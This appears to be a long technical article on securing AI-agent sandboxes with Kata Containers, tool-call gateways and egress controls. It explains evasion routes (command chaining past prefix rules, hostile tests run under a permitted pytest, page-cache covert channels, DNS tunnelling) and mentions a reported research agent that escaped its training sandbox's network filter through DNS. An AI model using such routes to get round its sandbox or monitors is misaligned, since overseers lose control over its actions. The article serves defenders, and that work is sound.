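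Some attackers won't wait for a flaw to be published. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two OpenAI models did original security research to break into a hardened simulated network, although the test did not involve Kata. Models this capable may also be working inside Kata sandboxes. Installing updates promptly is still necessary, but it can't protect against a flaw that the agent finds before anyone else does.

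### Does Kata trust the guest too much?

Edera, which sells a rival product that also runs containers in virtual machines, blames CVE-2026-24834 on Kata's design. It argues that Kata trusted the guest. When engineers remove the hypervisor from the path between a guest and its storage to gain speed, they leave the guest kernel to enforce a rule on itself.

Edera's own product supplies the guest's system image as a read-only disk. Every read and write passes through the hypervisor, which can reject a write regardless of what the guest kernel does. The company also says that the host doesn't trust the program that manages containers in the guest and gives it only narrow permissions, so an attacker who took over that program would get only those permissions.

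Kata promises in its threat model to protect the host and the cluster, and Edera agrees that the hypervisor boundary held in this case, so by that measure the design worked. But Kata also describes hardware virtualisation as "a second layer of defense", and a second layer is less useful when the first one fails easily. An attacker who becomes root in the guest can read everything in the pod, switch off any check that runs there, and start looking for a way to the host.

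Edera's general principle seems right, and the two guest-to-host flaws support it better than the flaw Edera wrote about. In 2020, a guest could trick Kata's host runtime with something it had set up in advance. In 2026, virtiofsd carried out requests that it should have refused. In both cases, host software relied on the guest to behave correctly, so an attacker with root in the guest could exploit it.

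This doesn't show that Edera's product is safer. The company's article reports no attacks on its own system and no measurements, and it dismisses the performance overhead of its design as a "rounding-error". A fair comparison would need outside researchers to attack both products with similar effort. Researchers have publicly attacked Kata for six years, and some of its known flaws were found that way.

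It makes sense for an operator who has already chosen Kata to assume that an attacker may take control of the guest. That means keeping long-lived credentials out of the pod and running the checks on commands and connections outside it.

### What sandboxes can learn from shared storage

An attacker may be able to learn something about a neighbouring sandbox without escaping their own, by using a side-channel attack to infer secrets from effects such as timing. Abudraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Isolation Failure From Shared Storage*, found that Kata's protection against these attacks depends on how the operator sets up storage. The Stack, a technology news site, wrote without that condition that Kata's hardware boundary "naturally mitigates side-channel attacks".

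Linux keeps recently read file data in spare memory, called the page cache, because memory is much faster than a disk. The whole host shares this cache, so if two sandboxes use the same stored file and one reads part of it, the other may find that the same part now loads faster and infer that somebody read it recently. A pattern of reads can reveal which programs another customer is running or what those programs are doing, though it doesn't expose any private contents.

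Abudraham and colleagues tested Docker, two versions of gVisor, Kata 3.26.0 and ordinary QEMU virtual machines. In the first set of tests, Kata used QEMU or Cloud Hypervisor and shared its files through virtio-fs. The researchers timed one sandbox's reads in two phases, before and just after another sandbox accessed the data, and collected 10,000 samples per phase in each environment. Reads were generally faster in the second phase for Docker, both versions of gVisor and both Kata configurations. The QEMU virtual machines also leaked when they used the host's cache, but the difference disappeared when the researchers set their disks to bypass it with QEMU's `cache=none` option.

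They then gave Kata block storage through devicemapper and ran 200 trials for each configuration. In some configurations, the "disk" was a file on the host that Linux presented as a disk through a loop device. In others, it was a physical storage device. The table gives the average read time before the other sandbox had touched the data, divided by the average read time afterwards. A figure well above 1 means that the sandbox reading the data could detect the other's activity.

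| Storage behind Kata's virtual disk | QEMU | Cloud Hypervisor | Firecracker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host file, using the host's cache | 1.70–1.81 | 2.61–2.84 | 1.79 |
| Host file, bypassing the host's cache | 0.79–0.89 | 0.97 | 1.03 |
| Physical storage device | 0.96–1.03 | 0.89–0.99 | 0.98 |

The leak depended on whether both sandboxes' reads reached the same file in the host's cache, not on the choice of VMM. Even Firecracker, which has very few devices, leaked when its disk was a cached host file. Two virtual machines using a physical device could still share unchanged blocks of an image, but the host had no common file to cache for them.

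The averages are fairly noisy. One QEMU configuration has a ratio of 0.79, which would mean that reading the data beforehand made the next read slower. That is probably due to chance or an unrelated effect, and it suggests that 200 trials could miss a small leak. The large differences in the top row are much harder to attribute to chance or unrelated effects.

A busy server doesn't necessarily hide the signal. The researchers limited the host to 8 gigabytes of memory and ran up to 60 programs that constantly read files in the background. For Docker, gVisor and Kata, reads of untouched data slowed by orders of magnitude while reads of recently used data stayed comparatively fast, so the gap between them became easier to see.

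Less is known about how much an attacker could learn from a Kata sandbox. The researchers also tried to identify six actions on a WordPress website, such as publishing a post or adding a user, from traces left by its database. They picked the right action 97.7% of the time in gVisor's systrap mode and 49.7% in its KVM mode, compared with 16.7% for random guessing. They did not run this test on Kata, whose extra layers may or may not blur the signal as gVisor's KVM mode did.

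An attacker can also use the page cache to send data between sandboxes. Abudraham and colleagues did this between two gVisor sandboxes at 291 bits per second with systrap and 357 with KVM, with error rates below 2%. At the slower speed, sending a 256-bit encryption key would take less than a second. They gave no speed for Kata. If the method works there, an attacker who controlled two sandboxes on one server could pass a secret from a sandbox without network access to one with network access.

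Agent sandboxes are prone to this leak because a warm pool starts many copies from one template, and so from one image. Moving from virtio-fs to block storage doesn't necessarily fix it. The cached host file in the table resembles the devicemapper setup in containerd's quick-start guide, so an operator who follows that guide may still have the leak while believing that block storage has removed it.

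Kata's own setting for bypassing the cache, `block_device_cache_direct`, did not help either when the storage was backed by a cached host file, and the leak stayed about as large. Turning on direct I/O for the loop device, which makes its reads bypass the host's cache, did work for Kata, as did using a physical storage device. The researchers did not find a setting that removed the leak from virtio-fs.

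Direct I/O is the easier change for an operator who already uses loop devices, though it loses some of the cache's speed. An operator who must keep virtio-fs can instead run different customers' sandboxes on different servers, because the leak works only when the attacker and victim share a host.

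## What does a gateway check, and how does it hold an agent to permitted commands?

A gateway allows or blocks each tool call before anything runs in the sandbox. It can strictly limit which commands an agent may run, but it checks only the request, not what a program does afterwards.

### The path of a tool call

Suppose an agent that maintains an online shop asks to restart the checkout service. In Podala Narasimha's design, the request goes to the gateway first. Agentgateway, a Linux Foundation project, is one open-source gateway.

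The gateway first authenticates both the agent and the person it is working for. If it checked only the agent, a junior employee could use an agent with broader permissions to do things the employee isn't allowed to do (the confused-deputy problem). The gateway therefore exchanges the user's access token for a more limited one that names both the user and the agent, and the tool does only what both are allowed to do. Many operators omit even basic authentication. InfoQ's *Securing MCP in Production* cites March 2026 figures from Adversa AI, which scanned more than 500 MCP servers and found that 38% had no authentication on critical endpoints.

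The gateway then checks that the tool is in its registry and has not changed since someone approved it. For each tool, the registry holds a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the tool's name, description and parameters, which changes if any of them do. This check would have caught the malicious server in the NSA's WhatsApp example. InfoQ notes that the MCP specification does not include such a check, so operators have to add it themselves. *MCP-DPT* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026) maps the existing defences for MCP and finds that most protect individual tools, with persistent gaps in the supply chain that delivers those tools.

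Podala Narasimha would reject or quarantine any server whose tool descriptions change. InfoQ would let cosmetic changes through automatically and send only material ones to a person, because reviewers who face too many false alarms start to approve everything. But one new sentence in a tool's description can redirect the agent even if the parameters stay the same, so it seems safer to count any rewording of a description as material.

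If the tool passes, the gateway sends a structured request to a policy engine. The request identifies the agent, the user and the tool, and includes the tool's arguments and some facts about the session. Open Policy Agent (OPA) is a common choice of engine, and its rules are written in a language called Rego.

*Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) defines three possible decisions: allow, deny, and escalate to a person. The same inputs must always produce the same decision, so the policy engine cannot contain a language model. The engine must also fail closed, denying the call if the agent's credential has expired or no rules exist for the tool. The drawback is that agents stop working whenever the policy service is down.

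If the engine allows the restart, the gateway forwards the call to the tool's server. That server holds the credentials for the cluster, and the agent never has them. If the engine denies the restart, the gateway returns a reason. If the call needs approval, the gateway suspends it until someone approves or rejects it.

The tool's result also passes through the gateway, which can limit its size, remove hidden markup and label it as data from a tool. Podala Narasimha treats these steps as hygiene and does not rely on them to block prompt injection. Finally, the gateway logs the call. Red Hat recommends recording the tool, its parameters with any secrets removed, the user or token behind the call, and the time. A sudden run of refused calls in the log is often an early sign that somebody has hijacked an agent.

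Uchibeke, who founded the company that develops the policy engine, tested it in a public contest where people tried to talk an AI banking agent into making unauthorised transfers. They succeeded in 588 of 788 attempts (74.6%) under a permissive policy and in none of 879 under the strictest, which gave the agent no capabilities and a transfer limit of $0. The result shows that the engine kept applying its rules no matter how thoroughly contestants had persuaded the model, but not how safe a policy that allowed useful work would be.

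His engine also relies on the agent's own framework to call it before each action. Pirch and colleagues found a similar weakness in agents' file-access checks. A separate gateway avoids this weakness as long as it is the only route to the tools' credentials.

### Why a rule needs the arguments

A list of permitted tools is too coarse. An agent might use `k8s_scale` to raise a service from five running copies to ten before a busy weekend, or to cut it to none and take the shop offline. A rule that checks only the tool's name must allow both or refuse both.

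Podala Narasimha's sample policy therefore looks at the arguments. With the message reworded, its rule about scaling is:

```rego
deny contains "replicas must stay above zero" if {
    input.tool == "k8s_scale"
    input.args.replicas == 0
}
```

Here, `input` is the structured request from the gateway. If both conditions in braces are true, Rego adds the message to a set of objections. The rules that allow calls apply only if this set is empty. They let an agent read data in its own namespaces (named divisions of a Kubernetes cluster) and open pull requests (proposed changes that a person reviews) in approved code repositories. They also let it scale or restart production services, but only with a person's approval. The policy refuses any call that no rule allows.

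The policy as printed has a small error. Podala Narasimha intends agents to scale services in development namespaces freely, but the policy refuses these requests because its only rule for allowing such changes requires a namespace that begins with "prod-". The error is a good argument for refusing by default, since a forgotten rule then blocks some work but does no damage.

The gateway should also reject arguments of the wrong type before it evaluates any rules. The rule above compares `replicas` with the number 0, so it would not match the text "0". In Uchibeke's contest, where people attacked the system, 173 of the 2,419 refusals (about 7%) were for requests with missing fields, incorrect types or other incomplete information.

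According to InfoQ, a flaw in Microsoft's Azure MCP Server, CVE-2026-26118, let an attacker obtain the server's access token through a single argument. The attacker could put a web address where the server expected a cloud resource identifier, and the server would contact that address and send its token along. Authentication did not prevent this, because the attacker could use a valid account. A rule that accepted only well-formed identifiers might have blocked the attack, as might a restriction on the server's outbound connections.

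### Sorting tools by risk

Operators rarely have time to write detailed rules for every tool, so many sort tools into tiers and set a default for each tier. Podala Narasimha's tiers depend on what a tool does and where it does it. In the table below, "staging" means a full test copy of the production system.

| Type of tool | Development | Staging | Production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observe (read data) | Runs | Runs | Runs |
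| Propose (open a pull request or produce a trial plan) | Runs | Runs | Runs, and a person reviews the proposal |
| Act (change something directly) | Runs | Runs and notifies someone | Waits for approval |
| Destroy (delete something) | Waits for approval | Waits for approval | Refused |

He recommends offering a "propose" version of every tool that takes actions. An agent that needs to change a setting can then open a pull request, which shows the reviewer exactly what will change and leaves a history that makes the change easy to undo.

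*MCP Bridge* (Ahmadi, Sharif and Banad, 2025), an earlier system of this kind, gave each tool one of three risk levels. Low-risk tools ran immediately. For a medium-risk tool, the gateway stored the request, returned an identifier, and ran the request only after receiving a confirmation. High-risk tools also ran immediately, but inside a Docker container.

Oddly, the highest level needed no confirmation. A container can protect the machine from a tool's code, but it doesn't stop the tool from deleting records in a remote database. The scale combines two separate questions, whether a tool's code is safe to run and whether anyone wants the action. An operator has to answer both for each tool, and some tools need both a sandbox and an approval. Today a Kata virtual machine would also be a stronger choice than Docker for the highest level.

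The confirmation step also had a weakness. In Ahmadi and colleagues' example client, the program that ran the agent's loop asked the user to confirm and then sent the confirmation itself. An attacker who took over that program could presumably have confirmed their own requests. It is safer for the gateway to ask the user directly, through a channel the agent cannot use.

A general shell tool doesn't fit into any one tier, because it can read a file in one call and delete the whole project in the next, so the gateway has to check each command.

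### A small command allowlist

Consider a tool called `run_command` for an agent that fixes bugs. The agent needs to run the project's tests with pytest, a common test runner for Python, and to see which files it has changed, which the version-control program git can tell it. The tool accepts a command as a list called `argv`, in which the first element is the program and the others are its arguments. This Rego policy permits two commands and refuses everything else:

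```rego
package tools.run_command

default decision := "refuse"

permitted := {
    ["pytest", "-q"],
    ["git", "status", "--short"],
}

decision := "allow" if {
    input.tool == "run_command"
    input.args.argv in permitted
}
```

The table shows its decision on four requests.

| Requested command | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `["pytest", "-q"]` | Allow | It is identical to a permitted list. |
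| `["git", "status", "--short"]` | Allow | It is identical to a permitted list. |
| `["git", "reset", "--hard"]` | Refuse | The policy permits git only with `status --short`. This command would discard unsaved changes to the project. |
| `["pytest", "-q", ";", "git", "reset", "--hard"]` | Refuse | It begins like a permitted command but has four more elements. |

The last request shows why the policy compares lists and not strings. A shell treats a semicolon as a separator between commands. If the tool accepted a single string and the rule checked only how it began, `pytest -q; git reset --hard` would pass and the shell would run both commands. With a list, the tool doesn't use a shell. Even if a looser rule permitted extra arguments, pytest would receive the semicolon as an argument and look for a file with that name.

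This works only if the tool runs the same list that the gateway checked. Some tools paste their arguments into a string and give it to a shell. According to InfoQ, 13 of 30 vulnerabilities in MCP software from the first 60 days of 2026 involved unchecked input that reached a shell or another interpreter. In its example, a tool inserts a username into a command, so a username that contains a semicolon can add a second command. Checking that the username is text doesn't prevent this, because the harmful username is also text. The gateway can't check what a tool does with its arguments, so InfoQ recommends an automatic check that blocks any new version of a tool if its code passes a parameter to a shell.

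Red Hat gives the same advice about lists, but prefers not to offer a shell at all. A tool that lists the files in a directory can do so in its own code, so the gateway checks a directory name instead of a command. Several narrow tools take more work to build than one `run_command` tool, but their rules are much easier to get right.

Because it matches commands exactly, the policy above also refuses `["pytest", "-q", "tests/test_cart.py"]`, a harmless request to run a single test file. Frequent refusals like this will slow an agent down. To loosen the rule safely, the operator has to know every option the program accepts.

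The list also identifies a program only by name, and the system runs the first program it finds with that name. If the agent can write to a directory where the system looks for programs, the command `pytest` could run a different program. The read-only root filesystem in the hardened pod specification makes this substitution harder. A guide on Mintlify to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, describes a setting that restricts a name to particular file locations.

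### How Codex matches commands

OpenAI's *Rules* explains that Codex compares each rule with the beginning of a command's argument list. A rule with the pattern `["gh", "pr", "view"]` matches `gh pr view 7888`, which displays a pull request on GitHub, and still matches if further options follow. It does not match `gh pr --repo openai/codex view 7888`, because the third element is `--repo` instead of `view`. Each rule allows the command, asks the user, or forbids it, and if several rules match, the strictest one applies. A rule's author can add examples of commands that should and should not match, which Codex checks when it loads the rules.

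Prefix rules are more convenient than exact lists, but they permit every option that can follow the prefix, including ones the rule's author never considered. Shorter prefixes are riskier because they permit more, so a rule for `git` allows everything the program can do, not just a fairly harmless operation like `git status`. Codex can suggest a new rule when it asks for permission, and OpenAI tells users to review the suggested prefix carefully. This review matters because a short prefix would let a hijacked agent run more commands.

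Models often combine several commands in one shell string, such as `git add . && rm -rf /`, where the second command would delete everything it can. If the string contains only plain words and simple connectors, Codex splits it and checks each command separately, so a rule that allows `git add` does not allow the deletion. If the string contains more complex features, such as variables, wildcards or redirection, Codex treats it as one call to the shell without splitting it, and a rule about git does not match that call.

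This is safe for rules that allow commands, because a string that Codex cannot analyse gets no automatic permission. It is less reliable for rules that forbid commands, because a rule against a program cannot match the program's name inside a string that Codex has not split. A list of permitted commands is therefore generally safer than a list of forbidden ones, because it blocks a command that the software cannot analyse instead of letting it through.

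### Why a permitted command can still run anything

A test runner executes the code in a project's test files, and an agent that fixes bugs usually has permission to edit those files. The agent can therefore put any code into a test and run it with `pytest -q`. The gateway allows this every time because the operator permitted the command, so the operator has in effect permitted the agent to run any code.

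The same is true of interpreters such as Python, which run whatever code they receive, and of build tools, which follow instructions in the project's files. Even git can start helper programs named in its configuration, so a git command described as "read-only" normally changes nothing, but that is not guaranteed. Preventing the agent from editing the tests would not solve the problem, because the project may come from an attacker. Scanning the code would not solve it either, because no scanner can reliably predict what an arbitrary program will do.

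Commands that install packages or test and build a project can run code from the project or from packages that strangers wrote, which is easy to overlook when writing rules. The samples in the Mintlify guide allow several package managers to run all three kinds of command without asking, and describe them as standard operations. In Codex, the consequences are serious because, according to OpenAI, "allow" means that the command runs outside the sandbox. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* says that coding agents run command-line tools with all the user's permissions. Uchibeke quotes NVIDIA as saying that "application-level controls are insufficient", because an application cannot monitor what happens after it hands control to another program.

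Commands that the gateway permits should still run inside the Kata virtual machine, and approval should never reduce their isolation.

A command allowlist still stops common accidents, such as an agent discarding a day's work with `git reset --hard`, and keeps the log short enough for people to read. It can also properly restrict a program that does not load code. But if any permitted command loads code, the operator should choose the sandbox's files, credentials and network access as though the agent had a full shell.

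### Controls beyond the gateway

Suppose the gateway allows `pytest -q`, and a hostile test then starts a second program. The gateway receives only the request for pytest. The guest kernel handles the start of both programs, because a process has to make a system call to start another one. Whether kata-agent receives any request depends on how the tool delivers its commands.

If the tool uses the Kubernetes exec function, which starts a command in a running container, the command passes through the node's software to Kata's shim. The shim sends kata-agent an ExecProcess request. If the sandbox contains a small web server that accepts commands, as in Agent Sandbox's Firecracker example, that server starts pytest itself and kata-agent receives no request.

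Operators can give kata-agent its own policy, also written in Rego, as Kata Containers' *Kata Agent Policy* describes. kata-agent uses a copy of OPA inside the virtual machine to check each request from the shim against this policy. The line `default ExecProcessRequest := false` blocks every exec request unless another rule permits it, and operators can add rules that permit particular commands.

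An operator could therefore put a second copy of the command allowlist here, in case an attacker steals a Kubernetes credential and uses exec to reach the sandbox without going through the gateway. The project's sample rule, however, joins the arguments into one string before comparing them, so it cannot distinguish two arguments from one argument containing a space. A rule for agents should compare the argument lists directly.

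The policy does not cover programs that other programs start. According to Microsoft's *Security policy for Confidential Containers on Azure Kubernetes Service*, the rules apply to calls that reach kata-agent from outside the virtual machine. The hostile test starts its second program through a system call to the guest kernel, without calling kata-agent. A running program can therefore start others even if the policy refuses every exec request.

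The policy has a different purpose. It is mainly used in confidential containers, where kata-agent has to protect the workload from harmful requests by host software, including Kata's own shim. To stop the host from replacing the policy, the shim attaches a hash of it to the virtual machine in a hardware field that nobody can later change, and kata-agent rejects any policy that does not match. The customer can also check the hash remotely. Ordinary Kata pods lack this protection, and Kata Containers warns that the host might alter their policy or replace kata-agent.

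A tool called genpolicy writes these policies from a pod's specification. Each policy lists the containers the pod should have, with their commands, storage and environment variables. Kata Containers advises users to review the generated policy before relying on it. Contrast, a product for confidential containers, generates similar policies. According to Edgeless Systems' *Policies*, they prohibit anyone outside the virtual machine from starting additional processes in a container. This restriction suits a web service that runs one known program, but it would break a shell tool that relies on exec. An operator who wanted this restriction would have to deliver commands through a server inside the sandbox.

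It is also worth checking which policy a pod has, because the default policy in Kata's documentation allows every request, and the policy feature is present only in guest images built with it. Red Hat's *Set permissible policy for non-CoCo via operator* records a change that automatically gives non-confidential pods a permissive policy. For confidential pods, Red Hat's *Deploying confidential containers on Azure* requires administrators to disable at least exec requests. The sample policy in the same guide allows them, however, so an administrator who copies it unchanged leaves exec enabled.

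An operator needs controls inside the guest to restrict the programs that pytest starts. These include the settings in the hardened pod specification, since a child process normally inherits its parent's user account and lack of capabilities. Red Hat also recommends SELinux or AppArmor profiles, which limit the files and network functions that a tool's subprocesses can use. Removing unneeded programs from the container image helps a little, but the image for a Python project must still include Python.

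Podala Narasimha adds a rule for Tetragon, a monitoring program that attaches to the kernel. Under this rule, Tetragon kills any process in a sandbox that tries to open the directory where Kubernetes puts its access tokens. With Kata, the rule would never take effect if Tetragon ran on the node, because it would attach to the host kernel, while a script in the virtual machine opens files through the guest kernel. The operator would have to run Tetragon inside the guest, where an attacker who became root could switch it off.

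### Harmful actions that follow the rules

Even perfect enforcement does not prevent harm that the rules permit. The rule against scaling to zero does not stop an agent from cutting a service from 50 copies to one, which could be almost as effective at taking the shop offline. An operator could add a minimum for each service, but someone would have to know the right number and keep it up to date. Podala Narasimha accepts that a policy can be used to forbid arguments known to be bad but cannot be used to tell whether a permitted action is wise.

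Some harm comes from a series of calls that are harmless individually. Uchibeke's engine checks each call separately, so an agent with a limit on each payment could make many small payments that add up to a large one. A draft of his next version keeps running totals to prevent this. An agent can also do damage by repeating an action, even when nobody is attacking it. If a service keeps failing because its database is down, an agent might restart the service repeatedly and make things worse. Podala Narasimha considers such loops the most likely harm in practice. He proposes a circuit breaker that stops the agent after several failed attempts and calls in a person.

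Permitted actions can still do harm, so the usual safeguard is to have a person approve the important ones. In Podala Narasimha's design, the gateway shows the approver the requester's identity, the agent's reason, the exact arguments and the result of a trial run. The approval expires, and it is tied to a hash of the tool and arguments so that an agent cannot use it for a different action. Approvers should give most weight to the arguments and the trial run, because a hijacked agent can write a convincing reason.

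But people tire of approving actions, as Anthropic observed in its own users. Dartmouth's *Securing Agentic Workflows* (2026) therefore recommends saving approvals for unusual or risky actions, as does Podala Narasimha. If a company's agents make 1,000 calls a day and the gateway holds 1% of them for approval, someone has ten decisions to make and might consider each one properly. The other 990 calls depend entirely on the gateway's rules, so an operator who wants attentive approvers has to accept that nobody will look at most of what the agents do.

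Approval is least useful for commands that run code. `pytest -q` looks the same whether the tests are harmless or malicious, so an approver who sees only the command can't tell whether it is safe to run. They could read the test files first, but an agent may change those files dozens of times in an hour, and few people would keep reading them.

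## How is network access denied to code in the sandbox?

Kata does not limit what a pod can connect to, so code in a Kata virtual machine can open the same outbound connections as code in an ordinary container. Red Hat, which sells a version of Kata, points out that Kata treats a request that posts secrets to an attacker's server as normal traffic. In the company's tests, a pod protected only by Kata leaked its data. A hostile test run under `pytest -q` can therefore send the project's source code anywhere on the internet unless the operator adds a separate network control.

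### A packet's path out of the virtual machine

A Kubernetes cluster has a network plugin, which connects each pod to the cluster's network. The plugin creates a veth pair, a virtual cable with one end (usually named eth0) in the pod's network namespace and the other in the host's main namespace. Many virtual machine monitors cannot use a veth device. They use a tap device instead, a software network port through which the host exchanges packets with a guest. According to Kata Containers' *Networking*, Kata creates a tap device named tap0_kata and joins it to eth0. A packet from a script then takes this route:

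1. The script makes a system call, and the guest kernel builds the packet and passes it to the virtual network card.
2. The card's back end on the host delivers the packet to tap0_kata.
3. A traffic-control filter, which is a rule in the host kernel, redirects the packet to eth0. A second filter redirects replies the other way.
4. The packet crosses the veth pair into the host's main namespace, and the node forwards it to another pod or to the internet.

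An operator could drop the packet at step 1 with a firewall in the guest, but an attacker who became root there could remove it. From step 2 onwards the packet is on the host, where the attacker cannot change the rules without escaping the guest. Network plugins usually apply their rules at the host's end of the veth pair. These rules work with Kata because a script's packets, unlike its file accesses, have to cross the host. Firewall rules inside the pod's own namespace are less dependable because the traffic-control filters redirect packets before Linux's ordinary firewall handles them.

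*Steerability via constraints* (Winninger, 2026) describes a small system for one developer's machine that follows the same principle. The system turns off the firewall inside the agent's virtual machine and filters traffic on the host instead. The host accepts only address requests, pings and proxy connections from the virtual machine, and forwards nothing else.

### Four settings, from strictest to loosest

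| Setting | What the code can reach | What can still leak |
|---|---|---|
| No network interface | Nothing over a network | Whatever the tool returns as its result |
| Default-deny NetworkPolicy | Only the pods or address ranges in the policy | Data sent to those exceptions, which often include name lookups |
| Allowlist by domain name | The addresses behind the listed names | Data sent to a listed service, or to another site at the same address |
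| Egress proxy that checks program, method and path | The listed requests, from the listed programs | Data inside a permitted request |

A proxy can restrict access to a single destination more tightly than a domain allowlist can. Operators mostly use a proxy when an agent needs to reach several outside services.

Removing the network interface is the setting that is hardest to misconfigure. *Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026) runs each agent job in a Firecracker virtual machine without a network card. The guest can communicate only over vsock, on three ports that carry commands, start-up settings and requests to a proxy on the host. A program in the guest cannot bypass the proxy with a name lookup or any other packet, because there is no network interface to send it through. Tracekit Box does not work with Kubernetes, which normally gives every pod an interface. For a Kata pod, the nearest equivalent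 is usually a policy that denies all traffic.

According to OpenClaw's *Sandboxing*, the open-source AI agent's Docker sandbox containers have no network by default. OpenClaw also refuses to put a sandbox on the host's network and, by default, to let one join another container's network, which would get around the restriction. But sandboxing itself is off by default, and until a user turns it on, every tool runs on the host with the host's network access. An administrator can also exempt a tool from the sandbox, and the optional sandboxed browser has its own network, so an agent with the browser can presumably still send data out.

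### A default-deny policy with one exception

A NetworkPolicy is a Kubernetes record that lists the connections some pods may make or receive. This one lets every pod in a namespace called agent-sandboxes connect to an egress proxy and to nothing else:

```yaml
apiVersion: networking.k8s.io/v1
kind: NetworkPolicy
metadata:
  name: proxy-only
  namespace: agent-sandboxes
spec:
  podSelector: {}
  policyTypes: ["Ingress", "Egress"]
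  egress:
  - to:
    - namespaceSelector:
        matchLabels:
          kubernetes.io/metadata.name: egress
      podSelector:
        matchLabels:
          app: egress-proxy
    ports:
    - protocol: TCP
      port: 3128
```

The empty `podSelector` selects every pod in the namespace, so a new sandbox gets the policy without needing a particular label. The `policyTypes` line makes the policy cover both incoming and outgoing connections. Under Kubernetes' model, a covered connection is refused unless a rule permits it. The policy has no ingress rule, so other pods can't connect to a sandbox. If commands arrive through a web server inside the sandbox, the operator has to add an ingress rule for the router that sends them. Commands that arrive through exec travel over vsock and need no rule.

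The egress rule permits connections to port 3128 on pods labeled `egress-proxy` in the `egress` namespace. Adding a dash before the second `podSelector` would make the label and the namespace alternative conditions, so the sandboxes could reach every pod in the `egress` namespace on that port. Deleting the `egress` block leaves the sandboxes with no outbound connections, which Podala Narasimha considers the normal setting for a sandbox. In his design, a task that needs the internet goes through an inspecting proxy and requires a person's approval.

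The policy doesn't permit DNS lookups, so programs in the sandbox need the proxy's IP address to connect to it. The proxy looks up outside names for them.

A Kubernetes network policy can fail without producing an error. Kubernetes stores the policy, but the network plugin has to enforce it, and some plugins don't. A sandbox also gets all the access allowed by any policy that applies to it, so adding a second, more permissive policy widens its access.

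### Rules that use domain names

An ordinary NetworkPolicy identifies outside services by IP address range. That works for a database with a fixed address, but not for a service such as a model provider, which publishes a domain name and changes the addresses behind it. If an operator lists only the current addresses, the service may become unreachable when they change. Listing the whole range that the addresses come from avoids this, but other customers, possibly including the attacker, may rent servers in the same range.

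Cilium, an open-source network plugin, accepts domain names in its rules. It reads the answers to a pod's DNS lookups, which turn names into addresses, and permits connections to the addresses returned for a listed name. Podala Narasimha's sample policy for agent pods uses this feature to permit one model endpoint, along with the gateway and the cluster's DNS server.

The large cloud providers differ in what they offer, according to his comparison from late 2026. Microsoft's AKS has domain-name filtering as a paid add-on, which requires the Cilium version of Azure's network plugin and may slow down above roughly 1,000 requests per second per pod. Google's GKE has a record type called FQDNNetworkPolicy, which works only with its Dataplane V2 networking and handles at most 50 addresses per name. The standard plugin on Amazon's EKS has no such rules, so operators need to install Cilium or force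 traffic through a proxy. All three also sell private connections to their model services, which let a rule refer to a private address instead of a public one.

After the lookup, a domain-name rule works as an IP address rule, so it cannot distinguish a permitted site from an attacker's site at the same address. Sites behind the same content-delivery network often share addresses. A proxy can do better by reading the server name that a program sends when it starts an encrypted connection. Ghosh's proxy refuses a connection unless that name is unencrypted and matches the requested host.

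### OpenShell's egress proxy

NVIDIA's OpenShell runs an agent in a sandbox and sends all its outbound traffic through a proxy. The sandbox has its own network namespace, from which only the proxy is reachable, so a program that ignores its proxy settings still can't bypass the proxy. According to NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance*, the proxy gives the policy engine OPA each connection's destination, port and the program that opened it, and refuses the connection if no rule matches all three.

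The proxy identifies the program by reading the kernel's record of which executable file the process is running, then looking at the processes that started it. It hashes the file on first use and denies the connection if the file later changes. In one NVIDIA example, the Python package installer pip may reach the package site pypi.org but not GitHub's API, while GitHub's command-line tool may reach the API. A newly written script therefore can't use a connection meant for pip, but it can still run pip itself, so the check limits what an attacker can send without blocking it entirely.

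For web services, the proxy can also check each request's method (such as GET to read or DELETE to remove) and path. For example, an operator could let an agent read issues on GitHub but not create repositories. NVIDIA's *Write Your First Sandbox Network Policy* shows the default policy blocking a request, then demonstrates a read-only rule of this type. To inspect encrypted traffic, the proxy decrypts the connection using certificates that OpenShell makes the sandbox's programs trust.

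Two of OpenShell's defaults are easy to misread. If a rule has no `protocol` field, the proxy checks only the destination, port and program, then relays whatever the program sends. If the rule has the field, the proxy defaults to `audit` mode, which logs requests that break the method and path rules but still forwards them. A read-only rule in this mode logs delete requests but doesn't block them unless the operator sets `enforcement: enforce`. NVIDIA recommends starting in audit mode to learn what an agent needs, which is sensible for a trial but risky if nobody changes the setting afterwards.

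OpenShell can also intercept a request to an unlisted destination and ask the operator to approve or deny it, according to NVIDIA's *Network Policies*, which covers the related product NemoClaw. An approved destination stays open until somebody destroys the sandbox, so a hurried approval can last much longer than the task that prompted it. Ghosh's system asks for approval too, but a connection waits at most two minutes for an answer. Each sandbox can open only 30 approval requests per minute, which makes it harder for a hijacked agent to wear the approver down.

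OpenShell's proxy shares a kernel with the code it restricts, so an operator who combines OpenShell with Kata has to decide where to run the proxy.

### Closing the gaps in an allowlist

DNS lookups can carry data even when every other connection fails. When a program looks up a name, DNS servers forward the query to a server that the domain's owner controls, so the owner receives any text the name contains. Ghosh cites a September 2026 OpenAI report about a research agent in a training sandbox that reached an outside chatbot by tunnelling through DNS, which the sandbox's network filter did not cover.

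The solution is to keep lookups out of the sandbox, as the policy above does, or to limit which names the sandbox can look up. Podala Narasimha's sample policy lets agent pods look up any name. Replacing its wildcard with the model endpoint's name would close most of this gap. A lookup by a proxy could also leak data, so Ghosh's proxy does not look up an unlisted name until a person has approved the connection.

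Whoever controls a permitted domain can also make it resolve to a private address inside the operator's network. The sandbox might have no route to that address, but the proxy often does, and would make the connection on the sandbox's behalf. A proxy should check the address as well as the name. It should also look up the name only once and connect to the address it checked, because otherwise an attacker could change the answer between the check and the connection. NVIDIA's proxy rejects private addresses unless the operator has listed that exact host name or permitted the address range.

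The most valuable internal address is usually that of the cloud provider's metadata service. A rented server can query this service for its own configuration, and the response often includes temporary credentials for the operator's cloud account. On most clouds the service is at 169.254.169.254, which is in a range that OpenShell blocks regardless of settings. Ghosh's list of metadata addresses also includes some outside that range, such as 168.63.129.16, so an operator should check which addresses their provider uses. A default-deny policy blocks these addresses too, unless an exception includes them.

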